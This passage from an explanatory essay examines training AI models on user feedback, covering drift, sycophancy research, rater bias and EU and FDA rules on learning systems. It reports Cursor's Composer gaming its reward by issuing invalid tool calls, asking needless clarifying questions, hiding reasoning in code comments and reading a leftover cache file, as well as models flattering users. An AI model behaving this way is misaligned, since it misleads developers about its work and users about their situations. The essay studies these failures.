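In the first, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, which are the requests Composer writes to read a file or run a command. Composer learnt to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure would then never count against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as bad examples.

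In the second case, Composer learnt to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

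Cursor draws an optimistic lesson from these cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users who need their work done will not put up with cheating, so each attempt becomes something like a bug report.

The two cases support this argument less than Cursor suggests. Jackson and colleagues don't say how anyone discovered the broken tool calls. The calls may have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded this. Cursor credits monitoring, rather than user complaints, with revealing the second fault. Both faults arose while Composer was learning from real users, and the training discouraged them only after Cursor's staff fixed it.

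Cursor has also caught cheating in simulations. During Composer 2's simulated training, staff noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal. They added rewards to discourage unwanted habits as they appeared. With Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the cheating was more elaborate. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes how the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor found such problems with automated monitoring tools.

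No published study compares how quickly real users and simulations expose the same fault. Real use has one clear advantage, which is that the model cannot treat it as a test. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. But a higher reward means a better model only "if our reward truly captures what users want", as Jackson and colleagues put it. User feedback also leaves out any failure that users don't see.

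### Learning from ordinary conversations

Outside coding, researchers have tried to learn from the complaints and corrections users write during a chat. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 search 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Its labels agreed only moderately with human experts' labels on dissatisfaction, and somewhat better on satisfaction. GPT-4 then summarised what each user had wanted. The researchers used these summaries, and an instruction to keep the answers safe, to generate better answers, and built 20,281 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

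Training on these pairs improved three small models. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, Phi 3's length-adjusted score rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. However, GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, and a small model would probably gain from imitating GPT-4 even without user feedback. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained Phi 3 on pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback, and it scored 32.5%. User feedback therefore seems to account for about 2.4 of the 10.6 points gained. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly lower with the pairs based on user feedback than with the others. The evidence for user feedback was stronger when each model wrote its own answers, since all three then scored higher with user feedback than without it.

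Liu and colleagues got more discouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions where users had complained about the earlier answer, once from the question alone and once with the complaint included. They trained two small models on each set of answers. Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered scores in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learnt to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

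Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame such results on the judge models, which tend to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections. That could explain some of the drop, because judges do worst on problems they cannot solve themselves, and WildBench is the harder test. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise single answers without retraining them, so they haven't shown that better judges would reverse Liu and colleagues' results.

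*DRIFT*, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses complaints mainly to identify what the model should avoid. In each round of training, the model writes new answers to be contrasted with the ones users disliked. After two rounds on about 11,000 such cases, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. In a longer run, its score peaked in the fourth round and fell slightly in the fifth. A rival method that trained the model to imitate answers users had liked lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds, although it had fewer examples to work with.

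Real complaints may not be essential to this success. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with answers that GPT-4 had marked down, a larger, 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly more than it had with users' complaints. Longer answers also account for some of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. The smaller model's win rate rose by 9 percentage points, but by only 3 after adjusting for length.

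Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message more directly. For each token in an answer, they compare how likely the model was to write it with how likely it would have been had it already seen that message:

A = log [ π(token | conversation, next message) / π(token | conversation) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the token, given the answer so far. Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. The complaint counts against the unnecessary words. If the user had changed the subject instead, A would usually have been close to zero, so the model would have learnt almost nothing from the message. This gives the method some protection against noise.

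In a test with simulated users, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model to suit someone who liked short, casual answers, then reversed that preference after 250 exchanges. The model soon reversed its habits too. This supports the claim that continued learning can undo what a model learned from earlier feedback. But a model that adapts so readily will also adapt to bad feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation.

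### Whether anything else improved

Sceptics object that many of these gains were measured with the same signals the training was meant to raise. Cursor rewarded Tab for accepted suggestions and then reported a higher acceptance rate. It also trained Composer on users' responses and then reported that those responses had improved. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had also looked good in A/B tests.

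The objection is strongest for Tab, for which Jain reports only the number of suggestions and how often people accepted them. It is weaker for Composer, because programmers tend to remove code that breaks their program, so an edit they keep is some evidence that the code works. The edit can still contain a security flaw that nobody has noticed.

Cursor has measures that don't depend on users' reactions. CursorBench checks whether the code works, and separate tests cover its quality and whether the model edits files when it should only answer a question. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5. But Composer 2 also had extra training on code and a great deal of simulated practice, so the improvement can't be attributed to user feedback alone. Outside rankings of Composer 2.5, such as the Coding Agent Index discussed in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, have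 the same limitation. Cursor runs CursorBench on each candidate in the five-hour cycle, and those scores would help isolate the effect of user feedback, but Jackson and colleagues do not report them.

The research on conversations offers better independent evidence. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected for useful feedback. Its IFEval score rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers, rose from 62.5 to 63.3. Flattering a user does not raise the score on either test. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random, the IFEval gain was only 0.6 points, MMLU-Pro was practically unchanged, and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly.

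Wang and colleagues also tested for harm and found that training on complaints did not make their models easier to trick into dangerous answers, more toxic or more hostile to particular groups. This is reassuring about broad damage, but general tests missed the selective misbehaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and none of the benchmarks in these studies was built to detect flattery.

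## The view that the outcome depends on how the organisation governs feedback

OpenAI and Cursor both trained models on users' reactions, and in both cases the models learnt behaviour the company did not want. OpenAI had favourable numbers and released the flattering version of GPT-4o to everyone. Cursor noticed that Composer was asking questions to avoid risky edits, and changed the reward. People who hold the third view attribute the difference to what each company did with its feedback.

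People who hold this view treat feedback as evidence that someone has to interpret against a stated objective. When a bank customer clicks thumbs-down, the answer may have been wrong, rude, or correct but unwelcome. The bank should fix the wrong answer, reword the rude one and leave the unwelcome one alone. If the bank trains its assistant on the click without finding out the reason for it, and the assistant becomes vaguer about fees, they blame the bank's governance. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, similarly advises that when a system departs from its goals, its developers should adjust how they select data and frame the problem, then test again.

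### Reducing drift and preventing it

The weak version of this view is that an organisation reduces drift by aligning users' guidance with its objectives, which means getting the people who give feedback to judge what the organisation cares about. The strong version is that this alignment prevents drift.

At the invented bank, the assistant stated the card fee in 95 of 100 answers in January and 80 of 100 in June. Suppose a second bank has the same assistant and similar customers, but shows each rater the fee table and asks whether the answer matches it. If the second bank's figure falls from 95 to only 91, that supports the weak claim and refutes the strong one. If it stays at 95, the result fits both claims, though six months at one bank is too little evidence to show that drift will never happen.

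Experiments with other controls are better evidence that governance can reduce the harm from feedback than that it can prevent it. Meta limited the side effects of training on heart emojis by lowering their weight, and the filters that Williams and colleagues tried often reduced harmful behaviour without eliminating it. Neither team changed what users were asked to judge, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of guidance.

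The strong claim also becomes untestable if its defenders take every case of drift as proof of bad governance. To test the claim, an organisation has to write down its controls before it sees the results.

### Four things the bank can control

An organisation can decide who it asks for feedback, what it tells them to judge, how it weights or pools their signals, and which versions it releases.

The bank could start by asking compliance officers to check the assistant's answers against the fee table. Customers can judge whether an answer was clear, but those who have never heard of the charge for cash withdrawals abroad cannot report that the assistant left it out. The bank could also ask a random sample of customers for ratings, instead of relying on the few who volunteer, and ask them again once their statement has arrived.

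The bank could then change the question it asks customers. Customers asked "Was this answer helpful?" may reward reassurance, so the bank could instead ask "Did the answer give the percentage you would pay?", which directs their attention to its policy. It would need an experiment to find out whether people then judge what they are asked to judge.

Weighting customer approval against accuracy is hard because the weight needed depends on how strictly compliance officers score accuracy. Suppose 80% of customers approve of "most people pay very little" and 60% approve of "you will pay 3%", while officers score the vague answer 0 out of 100 for accuracy and the exact one 100. If accuracy counts for 10% of the combined score, the vague answer gets 72 and the exact answer 64. At 20%, the vague answer gets 64 and the exact answer 68. But a lenient officer might give the vague answer 90 for accuracy,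 since it is literally true, and then accuracy would have to count for more than two-thirds of the combined score for the exact answer to win.

The bank could avoid this problem by rejecting every answer that omits the fee and letting customers choose among the rest, instead of averaging. No amount of approval could then make up for an omission. This method is only as reliable as the check for the fee, and the judge model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment passed many conversations it should have rejected.

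Finally, the bank could add an update gate, a test that a changed system must pass before it replaces the current one. If one question in 50 is about cash withdrawals abroad, an assistant that gets all of those wrong and everything else right still scores 98% overall, so the bank would need a separate pass mark for that topic. Such gates might still miss a slow decline spread over many small updates.

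### The EU rule on systems that continue to learn

Regulators in Europe and the United States have written versions of this view into law. They allow AI systems to learn from use but expect the maker to keep that learning within limits.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing ...", and to ensure that any such loops are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures". This is close to the weak claim, since the legislators evidently expected some loops to remain.

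Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the rule in Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. It would therefore cover the bank's loan-scoring system, but probably not an assistant that only explains fees.

Nolte and colleagues also read the rule on feedback loops as applying only to online learning, in which a system keeps updating as new data arrives. A system that never updates can still be part of a loop, because its decisions change the people and circumstances it is later applied to. They think the developer may have to address such loops under Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle.

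The case is less clear if the bank's staff retrain the loan system by hand every month. The system keeps learning in the ordinary sense, but the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A bank could argue that monthly retraining by staff is not automatic.

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. In the final text, which the European Union published in July 2026, the requirements apply from these dates:

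- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are, or are safety components of, products already regulated under other EU laws, such as medical devices

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The bank's loan system could therefore keep learning from feedback for years without having to meet the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

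### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed scheme. A maker normally needs the agency's authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Seeking authorisation each time would be impractical for software that improves every few weeks. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, which lets it review future changes together with the device. Congress authorised such plans by law in December 2022.

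The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

- a description of the specific changes the maker plans, including how the device should perform after each
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, covering data, retraining and updates, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will limit the risks

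Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious skin lesions, and wants to retrain it on doctors' corrections. If the plan describes this retraining and the new version passes the tests in the protocol, the company can release it without a new submission and only has to document the change in its own quality records. The scheme also covers software that updates itself automatically.

If the company makes a significant change that the plan does not describe, or departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. The FDA counts a failure to meet the pass marks as a deviation from the plan. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally unlawful, and the agency can seek to have it seized.

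Some of the details guard against drift. The final test must use data separate from the training data, and this should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had no such separation. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a company seeking clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise drift could accumulate from one product to the next.

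The EU has a looser equivalent. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to a learning system that its provider (usually the developer) planned and documented at the first assessment. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out that assessment itself, whereas under the FDA's scheme an outside body decides whether the plan is good enough.

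Even a well-planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper written with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarms, which nobody has changed, now receive scores on a scale they were not tested with and may work less well.

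Official support shows that governments consider this kind of control workable, but it is not evidence that drift has fallen. The EU rule does not apply yet, and the FDA's guidance sets out procedures without reporting how devices performed under them.

### Vague and conflicting objectives

Critics object that an organisation can judge feedback against its objective only if the objective is clear. The bank's policy calls for "accurate and complete" information about fees. An answer that listed every fee the bank charges would be complete but almost useless. Customers and the managers who pay for the service also want short answers.

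The AI Act is no clearer. Nolte and colleagues point out that it requires "consistent" performance throughout a system's "lifecycle" without defining either word. It also lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy, and a system can look more robust by one measure than by another.

Defenders reply that an organisation can settle conflicts as feedback reveals them, instead of settling every one in advance. If customers keep complaining that answers about fees are too long, the bank's managers can decide that an answer must give the percentage and any fixed charge but may link to the rest. Without that decision, training might determine what the answers leave out.

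This is a good reply, but a precise criterion can be gamed. "Gives the percentage and any fixed charge" is easy to check, which also makes it a proxy. An assistant trained to satisfy it could put both figures in the last line of a cheerful paragraph that leaves the customer with the wrong impression. Composer gamed its reward in much the same way by asking clarifying questions.

### Whose objective counts

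A more serious objection is that the organisation's own objective may be biased. If the bank's policy were to push an expensive account, and good governance meant only keeping the system true to that objective, the bank would have to discount customers' low ratings of the sales talk. The better it controlled its feedback, the more firmly it would entrench a practice that harms its customers.

Part of the reply is that the organisation does not set all the objectives. According to Nolte and colleagues, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the provider wants. The FDA likewise expects a device to remain safe and effective for every patient group it is meant for. But these are minimum standards for certain products. They would probably not stop the bank's assistant from promoting an expensive account, although consumer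 law might.

Organisations also have some influence over how regulators' standards apply to them. CERRE notes that a provider can choose strategically how broadly to define its first assessment, since later changes are judged as planned or unplanned against it. In another of its examples, a retailer regularly retrains a hiring system on the past year's applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this requires a new assessment may depend on what the provider anticipated at the start.

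Defenders of the third view can also answer that feedback should be able to change the objective as well as the system. The bank would send complaints about the sales talk to someone with the authority to change the policy, and would keep them out of the training data until that person had decided. CSIRO's advice to revisit how a problem has been framed allows for this. But this approach depends on the bank being willing to listen to the complaints, and a bank that profits from the expensive account has a reason to ignore them.

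The people best placed to notice unequal treatment may also lack the data to prove it. To check whether the loan system has become harsher towards one ethnic group, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law gives special protection. The European Parliament and Council recognised that bias can come from the organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. The Omnibus therefore lets both kinds of organisation process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards.

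### Turning written principles into training

The third view also depends on written policies having some effect on models, and critics doubt that they do. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but the updated model was sycophantic anyway. Williams and colleagues gave their filter a longer set of written principles, but it did no better overall than their other versions. A policy has no effect on what a model learns unless the scores used for training reflect it.

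Defenders accept this and say it is why an organisation should control more than the policy's wording. They say a principle has to be built into the raters' instructions, the weights given to raters' signals or the test for release. After the April episode, OpenAI moved in this direction by planning sycophancy tests and treating bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Cursor also expressed a principle in numbers when it set the rewards that made Tab more restrained.

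That example supports the weak claim more than the strong one. Cursor could express "don't interrupt people for nothing" as a 25% threshold because programmers immediately show whether they want a suggestion. The bank has no equally quick signal for "don't leave customers with a false impression". It would have to rely on raters and tests that capture only part of what the policy means, and training could still reward violations they missed.

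## Whether users' ratings lean away from the objective

The pessimists' argument depends on users' feedback leaning systematically away from the organisation's objective. Most research on this has looked for one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user.

The claim that people reward agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the researchers calculated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about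 6 percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

In a second test, crowdworkers read a message containing a misconception and chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so when they chose the false answer, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered them.

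### Agreement that the user deserves

Agreeing with a user is often correct. If a customer of the invented bank correctly writes "I think the card fee is 3%", an accurate assistant will agree, and a thumbs-up for that answer doesn't suggest vanity. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) therefore separates warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement. Agreement is inappropriate when the model endorses what users say about the world, their wishes or themselves but should have corrected or questioned it.

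A language model grades the answers. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It uses both to flag any answer that fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. For example, if the fee is 3%, it flags "that's right, there's no fee" but not "that's right, it's 3%", although both are equally agreeable.

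Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand to check the grader, which matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged an answer that most of the researchers considered acceptable, so it is somewhat stricter than people.

### Three collections of human choices

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three existing datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to the public comparison site also known as LM Arena. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and its creators designed it to capture diverse values. The researchers then counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative:

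| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Ties reduce these gaps, since a rater can't favour the more agreeable answer when both are equally agreeable. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is a real but modest lean, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

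Much of the lean towards agreement appeared where agreement was correct. Agreement with valid factual claims was more common in preferred answers than in the alternatives, by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Inappropriate agreement was only slightly more common in preferred answers, by 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points respectively. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, which any organisation would want.

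For these reasons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results weaken the simple account that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery. But they do not dismiss the risk. A model trained mostly on conversations where the user was right may learn that agreement is rewarded in general, and so agree with users even when they are wrong. Training can also amplify a small bias in users' ratings.

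Chatbot Arena was a large exception to the averages when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relations, such as a tenant arguing that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. For these claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The exception matters because Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a deployed product, since its visitors ask their own questions and vote however they like.

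Raters in Chatbot Arena also favoured agreement more when a mistake would have had serious consequences. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders, and preferred answers were still more agreeable on average in every dataset. But pairs of graders gave the same verdict on only 71 to 78% of answers when deciding whether agreement was inappropriate, so a difference as small as 2 points could easily change with another grader.

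### What the datasets can show about instructions

The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims seems to support the hope that raters will stop rewarding agreement once someone tells them what to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena visitors may pick the answer they personally like, whereas Community Alignment annotators may approach the task with values more explicitly in mind.

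The contrast can't establish this, because the datasets differed in much more than their instructions. Some raters were volunteers and others recruited annotators, and they compared different answers to different questions. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want to be contradicted, and raters often reward agreement more in those conversations. Community Alignment has more claims about personal relations and about the users themselves. Comparing only invalid moral claims removes some of these differences, but one dataset may still contain mostly petty quarrels and another mostly plans for revenge.

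Language probably does not explain the low figure for Community Alignment, since the gap was 0.7 points among its English conversations. Nationality may matter more. When users made invalid factual claims, American annotators preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points, similar to the overall gap in HH-RLHF, though that figure rests on 375 comparisons from about 125 choices. But when users made contested claims about themselves, the same annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points. An average gap near zero can therefore hide opposite preferences on different kinds of claims.

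Measuring the effect of instructions would require showing the same answers to similar raters and varying only the instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not do this because they worked with choices that other people had already collected. Their comparison does show that a lean towards agreement is not a fixed feature of human judgement. An organisation cannot assume that its own users will resemble any of the three groups.

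### Agreement that no user asked for

Models can also become more agreeable without ratings from users. Some developers train with an automated judge, a language model that scores answers against written criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values from a catalogue of about 3,600 that seemed likely to push such a judge towards agreement, including empathy, courtesy and customer focus. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

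The researchers paired each rubric with one that favoured the opposite quality, then trained a copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each of the 40 rubrics. They tested the copies on more than 3,000 messages written to get a model to agree. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on rubrics favouring qualities such as empathy agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a copy trained on a neutral rubric.

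All 20 values shifted the model in the same direction, but the researchers had selected them to do so. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can cause the problem, but it doesn't measure how often commercial rubrics do.

Having an AI judge score the answers may not free an organisation from its users' biases. Under the customer-focus rubric, satisfaction was "the primary metric", and answers lost marks for putting abstract accuracy ahead of the user's experience. A bank that adopted those criteria would have built the same bias into its own training.

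A model may also agree more because of information about the user. Many assistants add a stored profile or earlier conversations to each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the tempting messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of their fictional author. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. Agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The matching profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

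This experiment used synthetic people and messages that targeted their particular traits, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. But nobody trained the models between the two conditions, so if the bank's assistant starts flattering customers soon after the bank gives it a memory, the ratings may not be the cause.

### When the rater is in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied the kind of situation in which Chatbot Arena's voters leaned furthest. It first measured how often 11 leading models sided with people who asked for advice. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

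The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and rated their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. They were also less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. An organisation that wanted its assistant to give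 sound advice would have got higher ratings for the version that gave worse advice.

Participants often described the endorsing models as objective, fair or honest. Asking users whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they liked it, may therefore not remove the lean.

The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, so they can't separate the effect of praise on ratings from the effect of criticism. A tactful answer that set out the other person's view might have earned good ratings too. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. All participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently to being told they are wrong.

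Thumbs ratings from a commercial product lean the same way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The risk to beliefs most often came from the model validating what the user already thought, for example by confirming an elaborate story of persecution. Conversations with moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall. Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study is observational, so something else about these conversations may explain the higher ratings.

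How strongly users prefer agreement depends on what they ask, so the evidence on whether ratings lean away from the objective is less contradictory than it looks. Averaged over ordinary questions, the preference is small, and much of it is justified. It can be much larger when users ask whether they have behaved well. The bank should therefore worry more about ratings from a customer who asks whether an overdraft was her own fault than from one who asks what the overdraft costs.

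Users' ratings could also favour reassurance, even when it involves no agreement. For example, customers might consistently prefer "Most people pay very little" to the exact fee. A test for sycophancy would probably miss this preference because the answer doesn't agree with anything the customer said.

### Who leaves ratings

Cheng and colleagues' participants gave ratings because researchers asked them to, but most users of a deployed product never rate a response. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed how 372 programmers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations.

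More people reveal their opinions in what they write, mostly when something is wrong. About 7% of turns in the Google data expressed a negative feeling and 1% a positive one. Among the ChatGPT conversations that Shi and colleagues searched, 12.8% contained written feedback, which was mostly negative. A dissatisfied user has to write again to get a better answer, while a satisfied one can leave. In the Google data, conversations with negative feelings lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. An operator that gives every message equal weight will therefore give frustrated users more influence.

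It is harder to find out how raters differ from people who stay silent. The best evidence comes from BlenderBot 3, a long-outdated chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that 31% of its users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that 19% of conversations contained one, compared with 2% of conversations at Google. Users clicked thumbs-up 51,338 times and thumbs-down 55,798 times, an approval rate of 48%. But crowdworkers who judged a sample of the unrated messages considered 82.5% of them good.

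Part of the difference arose because users were more likely to rate bad messages than good ones. Crowdworkers judged samples of the rated messages, and their verdicts, weighted by the number of likes and dislikes, put the share of good messages at about 68%. The remaining difference, between 68% and 48%, arose because users judged the same messages more harshly than crowdworkers did. Crowdworkers approved of nearly half the messages that users had disliked.

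The users may have been right, since they knew what they had wanted from the conversation. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports closer agreement in an earlier check on a smaller version of the chatbot, where crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

Hostile users had less influence on the ratings than one might expect, because people rated a smaller share of the chatbot's replies in conversations with many abusive or otherwise unsafe messages than in ordinary conversations. The difference was greatest for thumbs-up ratings.

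### How a vocal minority can reverse a majority

If raters were equally harsh about every answer, all the scores would be lower but the ranking would probably stay the same. The ranking can change when an answer annoys a few people enough to make them rate it, while the people who like it see no reason to.

In an invented example, the bank shows 10,000 customers the exact answer, "you will pay 3%", and another 10,000 the vague one, "most people pay very little". Of the customers who see each answer, 70% like the exact one and 60% like the vague one. But the 3% charge irritates people, so 5% of those who dislike the exact answer click thumbs-down, while only 1% of those who like it click thumbs-up. For the vague answer, 2% of those who like it click thumbs-up and 2% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down.

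| | Exact answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who like it | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Customers who dislike it | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 70 | 120 |
| Thumbs-down | 150 | 80 |
| Approval among raters | 32% | 60% |

More customers like the exact answer, but the vague one gets much better ratings. About 2% of customers rated each answer, so the bank couldn't detect this mismatch from the overall response rate. More data wouldn't help either, because a million customers who behaved the same way would produce the same percentages.

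The general rule is simple. Let p be the share of users who like an answer, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks. Then

approval among raters = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a share p of users like an answer, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click to rate it with probabilities a and b, a majority in favour appears as a minority in the ratings whenever b/a is greater than p/(1 − p). When 70% of users like the answer, this happens once dissatisfied users are more than about 2.3 times as likely to click as satisfied ones. BlenderBot's figures suggest that larger imbalances are possible. If its silent users would have agreed with the crowdworkers, dissatisfied users must have been about five times as likely to click. Xu and colleagues did not ask the silent users, so this estimate is only an illustration.

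The mix of raters can also change over time, which makes one month's approval rate hard to compare with another's. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that a growing share of the conversations Claude.ai users rated between late 2024 and late 2025 were potentially harmful. They could not tell whether the models had changed, users had come to trust them more, or different people had started leaving feedback.

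Some unhappy users stop using the product. At Google, programmers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant at all in the next. If the bank's most dissatisfied customers stop using its assistant, they also stop giving it thumbs-down ratings, so its approval rate rises even though its answers haven't improved.

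## How training enlarges a small preference

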